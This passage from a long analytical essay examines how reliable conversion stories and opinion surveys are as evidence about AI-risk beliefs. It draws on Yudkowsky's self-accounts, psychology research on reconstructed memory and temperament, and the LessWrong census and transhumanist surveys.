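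There are smaller discrepancies too. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he says that he had gone six years without updating, yet in 1998 he told the list that he had got large chunks of his 1996 essay wrong. In a comment under *Raised in Technophilia*, he says that nuclear weapons never struck him as a probable cause of total extinction, but in 1998 he listed dying in a nuclear war as one of the alternatives to a Singularity. (He may have meant most people and not everyone.)

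The date of the final break is also uncertain. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* puts it in late 2002, while LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* puts it in 2003. A reader of the first post found a passage from 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, a route he had dismissed in 1998 as "too damn slow". He still gave a reason for working on AI instead, and the reader couldn't tell whether he wrote the passage before or after the break.

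Archives can't show whether he flinched from the thought of extinction in 1996, because people don't write down the thoughts they flinch from. They also can't show whether the unfinished story changed his mind, or whether two years of work on safety had already changed it and the story only gave him the words.

*Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* is also a conversion narrative, which is the most damaging thing about it. In it, Yudkowsky wrote in 1998 that his first vision of the Singularity had been "suspiciously malleable to my own desires", but that his philosophy now contradicted his wishes and so deserved more trust. Ten years later, he described that period as one of deep self-deception. He was presumably sincere both times, so a person who reports having got over wishful thinking may be right but may also be mistaken.

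### How memory rebuilds an old opinion

Psychologists have found that people often work out what they used to think instead of remembering it. Michael Ross's *Relation of Implicit Theories to the Construction of Personal Histories* (1989) describes how. People start from what they think now, because that is easy to recall, and adjust it using their theory of how people like them change. Those who believe they have been steady remember their old views as closer to their present ones than they really were, while those who believe they have been transformed remember them as further away.

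Ross and Michael Conway tested the second kind of error in *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984). University students who wanted to improve their study skills first rated their current skills. Conway and Ross then randomly assigned them to a study-skills course or a waiting list. After the course, both groups tried to remember their original ratings. Students who had taken the course remembered rating themselves lower than they had, while those on the waiting list showed no such bias.

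The course didn't improve anyone's grades. But the students who took it reported more improvement than those who didn't, and expected better results. About six months later, they remembered their grades from that term as better than they had been. They seem to have assumed, without noticing, that they must have been worse before because they had taken a course. A student whose rating is 6 out of 10 both before and after a useless course, but who believes such courses add two points, will remember having started at 4.

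The people on the waiting list had also wanted help and had to remember across the same interval, so neither ordinary forgetting nor being the type of person who signs up for courses can explain the difference between the groups.

People make the opposite error when they don't think they have changed. Ross, Cathy McFarland and Garth Fletcher (1981) found in another experiment that students who had heard a message arguing that frequent toothbrushing is harmful later reported brushing less often over the previous two weeks than students who had heard a message in favour of brushing. The political scientist Gregory Markus found a similar effect among Americans who gave their political opinions in 1973 and tried to recall them in 1982. On most issues, their answers depended more on their 1982 opinions than on what they had said in 1973.

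Yudkowsky believes he has changed drastically. On his website, he has told readers to assume that a different person with the same name wrote anything from 2001 or earlier, and in his 2008 posts he gives his past selves separate names. On Ross's account, he should remember Eliezer1998 as more naive than he was, and several of the discrepancies fit that prediction. The real Eliezer1998 had admitted serious errors and had considered that his project might kill everyone. One man's posts can't confirm a theory of memory, and study skills are a very different subject from human extinction. But the match gives us a reason to suspect that he was less naive than his story suggests, and to make the same correction for any convert who says, "I never even thought about the risks."

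The same caution applies to people who say they have never changed their minds. If More or Goertzel remembers weighing the dangers of AI carefully in 1996, that memory needs support from a dated text as much as Yudkowsky's does.

### Learning how to tell it

Sociologists of religion came to distrust conversion stories for another reason. James Beckford studied Jehovah's Witnesses in Britain for *Accounting for Conversion* (1978) and noticed that their accounts were very similar. They described gradual, studious progress towards understanding, with help from other Witnesses, and tended not to claim the sudden revelation that many evangelical churches expect of converts. Their stories matched their organisation's view of how a person comes to the truth, and Beckford concluded that they had learned to describe their lives in those terms.

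David Snow and Richard Machalek argued in *The Convert as a Social Type* (1983) and in a review, *The Sociology of Conversion* (1984), that converts rebuild their life stories, so that events which once seemed unimportant become turning points and the old life comes to look like a mistake. These stories change as the group's way of talking changes. Snow and Machalek therefore advised researchers to treat them as evidence of how members of the group talk, and to be very cautious about using them to explain why anyone joined.

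The comparison with religion doesn't require AI risk to be one, since political groups and recovery programmes also teach people how to describe their past. In Yudkowsky's case, we can see where one of the stories came from. *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* opens with a passage in which Vernor Vinge recalls wanting interstellar empires and then running into the consequences of "unbridled optimism". Yudkowsky then tells his own story in the same form, with different childhood dreams. The proper ending in 1998 was to give up small dreams for a greater one. In 2008 he was teaching people to reason, so the story had to end with a lesson about reasoning, and most of the posts in the series state such lessons outright.

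Later members could learn from Yudkowsky's version. The 2022 post *Finally Entering Alignment* is one of many that link to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. If a recent recruit to AI safety says their optimism collapsed when they realised that nature was allowed to kill them, they may be reporting what happened, or they may have found that Yudkowsky's words described a vaguer experience well.

People also use these stories to persuade. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky says he is telling his because he meets would-be AI builders who have clever reasons for not thinking about safety. When they warn him that a careful project will lose to a careless one, he answers that he used to say things like that too. This reply is effective because it suggests that he understands their case from having made it himself and has already found its flaw. It also encourages listeners to see their own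 opinion as a stage they will grow out of.

Lyons, Hasell and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of such stories in *Conversion messages and attitude change*, using videos of Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist who went from opposing genetically modified crops to defending them. Viewers found him more persuasive when he explained his change of mind than when he only argued for the crops. They thought his arguments were stronger, but didn't seem to find him more trustworthy.

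A story of change also leaves out what stayed the same. One reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* said that Yudkowsky was unusually open about his failures but still wrote like someone who had never admitted one. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects evidence that he made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at every stage of his career. Its author later wrote that he should have either dropped his conclusion about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky or defended it better. The pattern is still relevant here because readers would miss it in a story about how much someone has changed.

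### Movement towards acceleration

Some people have gone the other way. In 2019, Matthew Barnett wrote on LessWrong about ways to stop an advanced AI from causing large side effects. In April 2025, he founded Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil. All three had worked at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and had received much of its money from Open Philanthropy. Mechanize set out to automate all work in the economy, starting by building simulated workplaces where AI systems could train. Some effective altruists saw this as a betrayal.

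Barnett's change of mind is documented in his writing. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he argued that GPT-4 understood what people value far better than older writing on AI risk had led readers to expect, and that risk advocates should have become less worried. Yudkowsky and others replied that they had never doubted that an AI would understand human values, only that it would care about them. So the two sides were partly disagreeing about what risk advocates had believed ten years earlier. Ross's work suggests that neither side should rely on memory to settle that, and both did spend much of the discussion quoting old texts.

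Barnett also wrote the essay mentioned earlier, which argues that the usual case for delaying AI is less utilitarian than it looks. His support for speed therefore appears to rest on an argument about values as well as the factual one about GPT-4. A suspicious reader could also attribute it to money, or to hope, since Mechanize's founders promised enormous abundance. Money from Mechanize is unlikely to explain the 2023 argument, which he made about a year and a half before the company existed, but he could have wished for abundance all along.

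It is less clear that Besiroglu and Erdil changed sides. A person can forecast AI progress at an institute funded by worried donors without sharing their worries. Outsiders saw three people leave a respectable research group to speed up AI, and assumed they had once believed in the risks and then stopped. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), the three founders attack Yudkowsky and Soares's book mainly for making claims that no evidence could test. Readers can assess that argument without knowing anyone's personal history.

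A conversion doesn't prove that the old view was wrong, because people convert in both directions. Yudkowsky moved toward risk advocacy and Barnett moved away from it, so each can tell the other, "I used to believe that." The former doomers who write to thank Verdon could say it too.

Stories about changing one's mind can show that hope sometimes misleads people, but not how often. Many people have no such story because they never changed their minds. A transhumanist may have hoped for long life in 1996, thought carefully about the dangers of AI and held roughly the same opinion since. People who quietly lost interest and left have no story to tell either. Suppose that hope misled 20 out of 100 hopeful people, and that ten of them later realised it and wrote about it. A reader would find ten stories, all blaming hope. The reader would also find ten if hope had misled 80 people and only ten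 of them had realised it and written about it.

### What an admission is worth

Testimony is still useful, because only Yudkowsky could observe his own hope in 1996. His old posts, used above to check his memory, are also testimony, but he wrote them closer to the time. A researcher who ignored what people say about their motives would have to guess them from behaviour, which usually fits several motives. The drift that Ross measured also distorted a real memory, since his students had rated their skills and remembered roughly what they had been asked.

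An admission also deserves more weight when it makes the speaker look bad, because people are usually slower to say such things, and so what they say is more likely to be true. Suppose that 60% of the converts whom hope misled say so afterwards, and that only 10% of other converts say it. Someone who thought it equally likely that hope had or hadn't misled a particular convert should, after hearing the admission, put the chance that it did at 60 / (60 + 10), or about 86%. The admission is weaker evidence if the convert's new friends admire such confessions, because converts whom hope didn't mislead then have more reason to make one. If 40% of them do, the chance is 60 / (60 + 40), or 60%.

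Yudkowsky saw part of this problem. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he describes a man who saw the danger in his own AI plans and cried out that he had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky avoided saying this about himself because it would have flattered him by making him seem so important. His admission about hope has a similar weakness. It makes his 1997 self look bad, but it helped him in 2008, when he wanted to persuade other enthusiasts that their optimism was blinding them. His statement that technophilia was not his ultimate flaw and his admission that he had feared losing status did not serve that purpose, so they probably deserve more trust.

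Anyone who wants to use a conversion narrative as evidence about hope could follow these rules:

1. Look for what the person wrote before they changed. If nothing survives, treat their description of their old opinion as a guess, and assume that a convert's guess makes the old self more foolish than it was.
2. Check whether the old self really gave a low risk estimate. Someone who accepted a high risk and now refuses to accept it has changed their values, and hope may not have distorted their estimate at all.
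3. Put the events in order. A motive that appeared after the change can't have caused it, and a plan that existed before the reasons given for it probably had another source.
4. Ask whom the admission helps today. Give extra weight to whatever is inconvenient for the side the person is now on.
5. Trust the odd details more than the familiar ones. Nobody had taught Yudkowsky that a proper conversion involves an unfinished science-fiction story or scruples about a donor, whereas "I was blinded by optimism" is something a convert could pick up anywhere.
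6. Don't count stories to find out how common something is, since people who judged the risk well from the start, or who never noticed their mistake, don't write them.
7. Judge the reasons separately from the life. The idea that an optimization process could steer the future towards any goal is right or wrong whether it came to Yudkowsky in 2002 or 2003, and whatever he was hoping for at the time.

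## Temperament as a common cause of hope and confidence

A lasting cheerful disposition could make someone both hopeful about technology and unworried about its dangers, even if neither attitude influenced the other. Converts usually explain their new opinions by the arguments they met and the mistakes they noticed, and seldom mention that they have always been anxious or cheerful.

Several traits might cause both hope and confidence. People high in dispositional optimism generally expect things to turn out well, so they may expect AI to cure ageing and also expect it not to kill anyone. People high in neuroticism, the tendency to become anxious or upset easily, may expect the reverse. Tolerance of risk works differently, because someone who minds danger less can look forward to AI calmly while giving the same risk estimate as everyone else. Such a person will seem complacent in a survey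 about worry, but not in one about probability estimates.

### Three causal diagrams

Suppose researchers find a correlation of −0.30 between people's hope for AI's benefits and their estimates of its risk, so that more hopeful people tend to give lower estimates. At least three causal relationships could explain this. In the diagrams, an arrow means that one thing causes another.

- Shared cause: hope ← temperament → risk estimate
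- Complacency: temperament → hope → risk estimate
- Reverse: temperament → risk estimate → hope

In the reverse diagram, people look forward to AI because they already think it is fairly safe. Hope lowers people's risk estimates only in the complacency diagram. If a friend convinced a hopeful person that AI would never cure ageing, that person's risk estimate should rise in the complacency diagram and stay the same in the other two.

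Without such an experiment, researchers can adjust for temperament by comparing people with similar temperaments. The table shows how this affects the correlation. Where temperament directly causes hope, their correlation is assumed to be 0.6. Where it directly causes the risk estimate, their correlation is assumed to be −0.5.

| Diagram | Correlation of hope with risk estimate | The same, after adjusting for temperament | Suitable adjustment |
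|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | −0.30 | 0 | Temperament |
| Complacency | −0.30 | −0.24 | None needed |
| Reverse | −0.30 | −0.26 | None helps |

In the shared-cause diagram, the whole correlation comes from temperament (0.6 × −0.5 = −0.30), so it vanishes among people who are equally cheerful.

In the complacency diagram, adjusting for temperament is unnecessary. It doesn't bias the result, since each extra unit of hope still lowers the estimate by the same amount, but it can easily hide a real effect because it discards all the differences in hope that come from temperament. If the correlation between temperament and hope were 0.9, only 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the variation in hope would be left, and researchers would need about five times as many people to detect the same effect.

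Errors in measuring hope make this problem worse, because they make up a larger share of the variation in hope that remains after adjusting for temperament. Suppose the true effect of hope is −0.30, and 70% of the variation in people's answers about hope reflects real differences. The measured effect would be −0.21 without the adjustment and −0.09 with it. A reader could easily conclude that temperament explained nearly everything, even though hope was lowering the estimates.

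Adjusting for hope is a mistake if the question is whether temperament affects the risk estimate. In the complacency diagram, temperament affects the estimate only through hope, so it would look irrelevant among equally hopeful people even though it is the initial cause.

In the reverse diagram, the correlation that survives the adjustment looks almost the same as in the complacency diagram. Researchers could still tell the two apart, in principle, by comparing equally hopeful people. Among them, temperament would still be correlated with lower risk estimates in the reverse diagram, but not in the complacency diagram. The comparison works only if researchers measure everything well and have left nothing out.

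Measuring temperament poorly has the opposite effect to measuring hope poorly. If half the variation in a personality score is noise, adjusting for that score in the shared-cause diagram still leaves a correlation of about −0.18 between hope and risk estimates. Hope would then seem to lower risk estimates, even though it has no effect on them in that diagram.

### Anxiety, trust and opinions of AI

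In Poland, calm people like AI slightly more than anxious people do. We would expect a much larger gap if anxiety were a strong shared cause of hope and confidence. Talik (2026), in *The mediating role of positive orientation in the relationship between personality traits*, analysed answers that 922 adults gave in December 2023. Neuroticism had a correlation of −0.11 with favourable attitudes to AI. "Positive orientation", a blend of optimism, self-esteem and satisfaction with life, had a correlation of 0.15, so it accounts for about 2% of the variation in those attitudes.

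Talik argues that neuroticism affects attitudes to AI through positive orientation. Each extra point of neuroticism was associated with an attitude score 0.35 points lower, on a scale from 4 to 40, and this difference fell to 0.17 after adjusting for positive orientation. But Talik measured everything at the same time, and the difference would also shrink if something else, such as good health or a secure income, made people calmer, more satisfied and more positive about AI. The ten-question personality test is another weakness, because the reliability of its Polish version ranges from 0.45 to 0.83 depending on the trait.

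An American study came closer to asking about catastrophe. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, found that most people rejected statements of doom, and that people who were less neurotic, less lonely and more agreeable viewed AI more favourably. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, adds that the participants were 402 adults who answered in June 2023, and that one of the statements was "I worry that AI will take over the world". An anxious person may worry more than a calm one who thinks a takeover equally likely, so more neurotic people would probably have agreed with this statement more even if they thought a takeover no more likely than others did. The same doubt applies to *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education* (2026), in which more neurotic Chinese medical students were slightly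 more concerned about privacy and data security.

*Attitudes towards AI* (Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues, 2024) found no clear link between neuroticism and attitudes to AI among 298 American adults. People one standard deviation higher in agreeableness were 0.27 standard deviations more favourable to AI, while people one standard deviation readier to believe in conspiracies were 0.22 standard deviations less favourable. Stein and colleagues suggest that trust explains both results, because most people can't inspect an AI system and have to judge the intentions of whoever made it. Trust is a more promising common cause of hope and confidence than calmness, since someone who trusts AI companies can believe both their promises of abundance and their assurances about safety.

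Stein and colleagues' questionnaire can't show whether hope reduces fear, though, because it measures both on a single scale from aversion to enthusiasm. Someone with great hopes and great fears, as many risk advocates have, would score in the middle, alongside someone who had never thought about AI.

More hope about AI does not always mean less fear. Talik cites a Korean study in which agreeable people had both more positive and more negative emotions about AI. *Generative AI-related employment threat, AI optimism, and employment anxiety* (2026), a study of students at a Chinese university, found almost no correlation between optimism about AI and anxiety about finding work. It found a small negative link only after adjusting for how strongly students felt that AI threatened to replace them. Whether that adjustment was right depends on whether the sense of threat affects optimism or the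 reverse, which the study leaves uncertain.

### How much temperament could explain

These figures allow a rough upper limit. All the traits that Stein and colleagues measured, together with age and gender, accounted for 14% of the differences in attitudes to AI. Suppose they also accounted for 14% of the differences in hope and 14% of the differences in risk estimates. The strongest correlation they could then produce between hope and risk estimates is

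√(0.14 × 0.14) = 0.14,

and only if exactly the same mixture of traits governed both. Better personality tests would raise the limit somewhat.

The real link may be much stronger than that. For *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) surveyed 159 Americans about the Singularity. The more good people expected from it, the less harm they expected, with a correlation of −0.38. The correlation between their feelings about it, such as whether thinking about it made them optimistic, and the harm they expected was −0.56. To produce the −0.38 by itself, a trait would need a correlation of about 0.62 with both the good and the harm that people expect. No trait in the studies above correlates nearly that strongly with attitudes to AI.

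So temperament, as psychologists usually measure it, probably explains only a small part of the link among ordinary people. The rest need not be complacency. Coelho and colleagues measured no personality traits, and the harms they asked about included loneliness, which is much less severe than extinction. Their statistical model fits the data well by most measures, but they assumed in advance that feelings shape expectations. Expectations could also shape feelings, since someone who expects the Singularity to make everyone lonely has a good reason to feel bad about it.

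Their model also shows how much adjusting for other variables can change a result. Taken alone, fear of the Singularity had a correlation of −0.30 with favourable attitudes to AI. In the model, which adjusts for people's other feelings about the Singularity, fear has a positive effect of about 0.32. Fear and those other feelings overlap heavily, so the model has to divide their influence between them, which makes it hard to read the positive effect as evidence that fear makes people like AI.

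### Who wants to live forever

A trait that explained the transhumanists' split over AI risk would also have to explain their wish to live much longer. The studies of human enhancement don't support the idea that a single optimistic temperament explains both.

Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, gave 1,007 people a story based on Yudkowsky's writing. In it, a scientist lets tiny robots replace his brain cells one by one, his body collapses, and he wakes up inside a computer. Participants rated their approval from 1 to 7. Those who did not believe in an afterlife averaged 4.58, those who were unsure 4.21, and believers 3.91. People who felt more strongly that their lives mattered also tended to approve less, with a correlation of −0.19.

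Belief in an afterlife could also be a common cause of hope and confidence, though it isn't a temperament. People who already expect to survive death have less to gain from a computer that would preserve them. Religious people may also see more danger in AI, since more religious participants in the study by Coelho and colleagues expected more harm from the Singularity (a correlation of 0.21). If both patterns held in one group, its less religious members would be more hopeful and less worried, even if hope hadn't reduced anyone's worry.

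Laakasuo and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that people who fear death more are more approving of mind uploading. Anxiety can therefore produce hope, for example in someone who dreads dying and sees one way to avoid it. If the same anxiety also makes AI look more dangerous, temperament will raise both hope and risk estimates.

If fearful people tend to be more hopeful, temperament could hide complacency instead of creating a false appearance of it. Suppose fearfulness has a correlation of 0.5 with hope and directly raises the risk estimate by 0.5 standard deviations for each standard deviation of fearfulness. That adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the correlation between hope and the risk estimate. If hope lowers the estimate by 0.25 standard deviations for each standard deviation of hope, the two effects cancel, and a survey would show no correlation. Researchers would have to adjust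 for temperament to see that hope was making people complacent.

Transhumanists seem likely to be high in openness to experience, a trait that includes curiosity and a liking for new ideas. *Personality and willingness towards performance enhancement and body modification* (Breivik, Sagoe and Loland, 2022) reports that, in a representative 2015 survey of 4,233 Norwegians, more open people were more willing to take substances that might improve their memory, fitness or creativity. The questions included a warning that the substances might shorten their lives, so willingness could reflect a strong wish for the benefit or a high tolerance of risk.

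Open people also seem to notice more drawbacks. In *Human enhancement and personality*, Grinschgl, Tawakol and Neubauer (2022) asked 199 people, mostly students, to write down what would happen if various enhancements became possible. Independent raters judged how positive or negative each answer was. More open participants gave more negative answers about personality-changing drugs, genetic selection and mind uploading, with correlations between −0.17 and −0.22. Breivik and colleagues cite this result but report it as the opposite. The effect is small, and Grinschgl and colleagues did not measure neuroticism or optimism.

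The Norwegian and Austrian results are compatible, because a person can think of many things that might go wrong and still want to try. Openness would then lead people to accept risk knowingly rather than to be complacent about it. Agreeableness doesn't fit the sunny temperament either, since agreeable Americans liked AI more but agreeable Norwegians were less willing to enhance themselves. None of these studies measured how likely participants thought an AI catastrophe was, so they can only suggest which traits are worth testing properly.

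### Anxious advocates and sanguine accelerationists

The stereotype is that risk advocates are nervous and accelerationists are cheerful. There is some evidence about the risk advocates. AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who work on making AI do what people intend, and about 250 effective altruists. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (AE Studio, 2024) reported that both groups were more neurotic than the general population, and that this was the largest personality difference. Both groups were also unenthusiastic about taking risks, especially the alignment researchers.

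AE Studio thinks sensitivity to negative emotion may be part of what draws people to this work. Spending a career on the risk of human extinction could also make a person anxious. Personality scores are fairly stable over a lifetime, which counts against the second explanation, but they can change.

AE Studio's finding is shaky. When about 1,500 effective altruists took a short personality test in 2018, the men were less neurotic than men in general, by nearly 0.4 standard deviations among those aged 21 to 30. The two surveys used different tests and reached different people. AE Studio recruited almost all its participants through posts on two forums, and seems to have taken its general-population figures from a study of Brazilians. In the 2018 answers, neuroticism also had no clear link with giving priority to long-term risks such as AI, after accounting for age and sex. If anxiety made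 effective altruists take AI risk seriously, the more anxious ones should have given it a higher priority.

Alignment researchers are also an imperfect stand-in for risk advocates, since some of those surveyed worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, though about two-thirds of the group supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. When AE Studio used personality and moral values to predict who would support this, the most useful predictor was how much a person valued individual liberty. This suggests that values mattered more than nervousness, at least for what these people wanted done about AI.

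Nobody appears to have published personality scores for accelerationists that would test the stereotype that they are cheerful. Their public manner is a poor substitute. Verdon admits that he exaggerated the bravado of his Beff persona, and it reveals little about how much he worries.

An informal poll asking readers of a forum such as LessWrong how much risk they take in their own lives and how much AI worries them would not settle the matter. With 30 replies, a correlation of 0.2 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.17 to 0.52. The poll would also miss most accelerationists, and the way people come to join a forum can create a negative correlation between hope and fear among its members that doesn't exist outside it.

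A useful study would give both camps the same personality test and compare people of the same age and sex. Matching for sex matters because men outnumber women nearly nine to one among the alignment researchers, and men tend to score lower on neuroticism. If the camps turned out to be equally anxious, anxiety could hardly explain their disagreement. If they differed, researchers would still have to check whether anxious people within each camp gave higher risk estimates than calm ones.

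### Steady traits and changed minds

Temperament alone can't easily explain why people change sides. Yudkowsky went from enthusiasm to alarm within a few years, and Barnett moved the other way. Their personalities presumably changed much less than their opinions did.

Temperament could affect how strongly someone reacts to new evidence. Suppose two people both start by putting the risk of catastrophe at 5%, and then hear three arguments, each of which ought to triple the odds. One triples the odds each time and ends up at 59%. The other is less easily alarmed, multiplies the odds by only 1.5 each time, and ends up at 15%. Both have changed their minds, but they now disagree because of their temperaments. This would also explain how two old friends from the same mailing list could hear the same arguments for decades and disagree more and more.

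This reply is plausible, but it can be made to fit almost any life story. We can always say afterward that someone who became alarmed was sensitive to danger and that someone who didn't was calm. To be more than a label for what happened, the explanation has to predict something else, such as that people who react strongly to warnings about AI will also react strongly to warnings about pandemics and nuclear war.

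Some people seem to expect every kind of disaster. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, describes research in which people's beliefs about the end of the world shaped how they responded to both climate change and AI. Asking people to estimate several risks would help separate a general expectation of doom from an opinion about AI. Someone who gives high estimates for everything may be reporting a mood or a world view, while someone who gives a high estimate only for AI probably has reasons specific to AI.

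Yudkowsky's worry seems to come more from reasons specific to AI than from a general tendency to worry. He later said that he never expected nuclear war to wipe out humanity, and the calm he professed about extinction in 1998 would be odd in a lifelong worrier, even as a pose. If one trait does connect the young enthusiast with the older risk advocate, it is more likely his willingness to follow a long theoretical argument to an extreme conclusion. That trait doesn't inherently favor hope or fear. The superforecasters who doubted AI risk tended to distrust such arguments.

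## What surveys of risk estimates measure and who answers them

Values, selection, departures and temperament could each explain why some people give higher risk estimates than others. Most of these estimates come from surveys, so comparing them requires knowing what the respondents thought they were estimating and who did not reply.

Before a survey figure reaches a headline, somebody writes a question and advertises the survey, some of the people who see it reply, each of them interprets the question, and somebody reduces the replies to a single number. The LessWrong census has had problems at nearly every one of these steps, which we know because its organisers write about their own mistakes.

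### A question with a misleading label

For more than a decade, the census has included a question about whether humanity will reach 2100 without any catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people. The question covers catastrophes from any cause, so someone who expects an engineered plague and thinks AI is harmless could give the same answer as Yudkowsky.

The question's label was once "P(xrisk)", short for the probability of an existential risk, and later became "P(Global Catastrophic Risk)". Either label would lead people to give the probability of a disaster, but the description underneath was about getting to 2100 *without* one. The organiser of the 2023 census pointed out the contradiction when writing up the results.

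That year, 493 LessWrong readers answered, and their median answer was 65%. According to the label, that is the chance of a catastrophe, but according to the description it is the chance of avoiding one, which would put the chance of catastrophe at 35%.

In 2024, the organiser at first asked for the probability that humanity would *not* make it to 2100 without a catastrophe. A reader asked for a version without negatives, and the published results describe the question as "fixed". This table compares the two years in percentages.

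| Chance of a catastrophe by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, trusting the label | 30 | 65 | 80 | 57.6 |
| 2023, trusting the description | 20 | 35 | 70 | 42.4 |
| 2024 | 10 | 30 | 65 | 38.7 |

If the label were right, the median would have fallen by more than half in a year, and nothing that happened in 2024 was reassuring enough to explain that. Most people in 2023 had probably followed the description. A few may have followed the label instead. Suppose the average person's real estimate was 38.7% in both years. People who followed the description in 2023 would then have averaged 61.3%, and people who followed the label 38.7%. To get the actual mean of 57.6%, the share who followed the label would have to be

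(61.3 − 57.6) / (61.3 − 38.7) ≈ 16%.

That is only a guess, since chance alone could easily produce a gap of 3.7 points between two groups of this size.

Estimates of the risk by 2100 should fall over time even when the question is clear, because each year leaves less time for something to go wrong. Someone who believes the yearly risk is constant and answered 30% in 2024 should have answered about 34% in 2011, despite being no more worried then.

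Some respondents also misread the scale. In 2024, the organiser asked for the probability that a fair coin lands heads, to catch people who weren't answering in percentages as instructed. Four of 261 people wrote 0.5 instead of 50. If they made the same mistake throughout, a 30% chance of catastrophe would go into the data as 0.3%.

The choice between mean and median can matter more than any of this. When 201 people guessed the year of the Singularity in 2024, the mean guess was 2677. After the organiser removed eight answers that were in the past or later than 3000, the mean fell to 2062, while the median stayed at 2040.

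### Who fills in the census

The LessWrong census had 1,090 responses in 2011, 3,083 in 2016, 61 in 2020, 186 in 2022, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024. The count depends heavily on who runs the census and how they advertise it, so the drop between 2016 and 2020 doesn't mean that LessWrong shrank by the same proportion. In 2023, mentions on two podcasts brought in about as many responses as a banner on LessWrong's front page. In 2024, the organiser was busy in December and promoted the census less.

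Small censuses seem to attract enthusiasts. The share of respondents who had read Yudkowsky's main essays thoroughly rose by about ten percentage points between 2016 and 2022. The organiser guessed that fewer people had found the later census and that those who did were unusually devoted to LessWrong. In 2024, 27% of respondents had written something that reached the front page, a figure the organiser did not believe held for the site's users in general. The share who had taken an earlier census rose from 25% in 2022 (*2022 Survey Results*) to 52% in 2024.

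These differences could affect answers to the catastrophe question. In 2011, the more involved members gave higher chances of a catastrophe, so a census that mostly reaches devoted members may produce a higher figure than one that reaches casual readers. The slightly lower median in 2024 is therefore a little surprising, but it would be unwise to read much into it because both the wording and the respondents changed.

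The 2016 census is the largest but one of the hardest to use, because its data file doesn't label its twelve probability questions. To compare years, the 2023 organiser had to assume that they were in the usual order. For the census that closed in January 2026, the organiser set out to cover more of the groups that have grown out of LessWrong or alongside it, including forecasters and effective altruists. That makes sense for a scattered community, but any change in the census's average could come from including more groups.

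Some people don't take the questions seriously. In the 2023 census, two respondents said they were practically certain that Barack Obama is secretly a hippopotamus, yet all 509 people who answered the final question said they had completed the census honestly and accurately. Two such answers hardly matter among 493, but in a survey of 44 people, two who believed 20% and wrote 100% would raise the mean by 3.6 percentage points.

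### A cataclysm by 2040

LessWrong readers are a poor substitute for transhumanists in general. The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members several times in the 2000s. Hughes (2007) reports in *H+ and Religion* that more than 1,100 members answered the 2004 and 2005 surveys, about 45% of them in the United States. One aim was to find ten statements people could use to tell whether they were transhumanists. Such questions are good for sorting people by outlook, but they weren't designed to measure how likely respondents thought a disaster was.

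*Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008) reported that almost a third of respondents to the association's 2007 survey expected emerging technologies to cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Reynolds was writing for the Center for Genetics and Society, a critic of human genetic enhancement, and concluded that a large minority of transhumanists were happy to promote technologies they thought would have "negative results".

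The quotation is probably accurate. Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, gives a nearly identical sentence, with 2050 in place of 2040, from a later survey by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank. Hughes had helped to develop questions for the association, so this is a second, non-hostile source for the wording.

However, the word "negative" is Reynolds's own. "Cataclysmic" usually suggests a disaster, but people also use it for any violent upheaval, so someone who longed for the Singularity could have agreed with the sentence. In the later survey, 52% of people who supported "singularitarianism" agreed with it, compared with 31% of everyone else. Hughes found that no other statement was as closely tied to supporting singularitarianism, but also warned that supporters don't necessarily think the Singularity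 would be good. Agreeing with the sentence shows that a person expected something enormous to happen soon, but not whether they dreaded it.

The survey shows that a third of the members who replied expected a cataclysm by 2040, not that transhumanists put the chance of one at a third. Someone who thought a cataclysm by 2040 slightly more likely than not could agree, as could someone who was certain of it, while someone who was certain of a cataclysm in 2060 should have disagreed.

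Reynolds also inferred that a majority foresaw serious conflict, because only 46% believed humans and posthumans would be able to live together in one society. But the other 54% would include people who weren't sure, people who thought posthumans would never exist, and people who expected everyone to become posthuman.

*Transhumanists as Nihilists, Continued* (Reynolds, 2009) added an informal online poll in which the think tank's readers chose the science-fiction film that portrayed the future most believably. *Gattaca*, about a society divided into genetic castes, won easily, and Reynolds took this as another admission that transhumanists expected a dark future. But readers could only choose from a list of films, and filmmakers tend to avoid futures in which everything goes well because they make dull stories.

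What the 2007 survey implies about hope therefore depends on what respondents meant by one word. If they meant a disaster, almost a third of these transhumanists supported technology whose dangers they could see, which would count against the complacency hypothesis. If they meant a glorious upheaval, their answers don't show how much danger they saw. Hughes's report is slightly clearer evidence that people in these circles took danger seriously, since every group in the think tank's audience wanted it to give higher priority to reducing global catastrophic risks. But people can want more work on a risk because they think it is likely, or because they think it is unlikely but would be terrible.

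### People who work on the risk

Surveys of people whose job is to reduce AI risk come closer to asking for a risk estimate. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The recipients were at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university research centres, or had recently left OpenAI. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports that 44 replied.

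He asked how likely it was that the future would have drastically less value than it could have had, for either of two reasons:

- Humanity had not done enough technical research on AI safety. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%.
- AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

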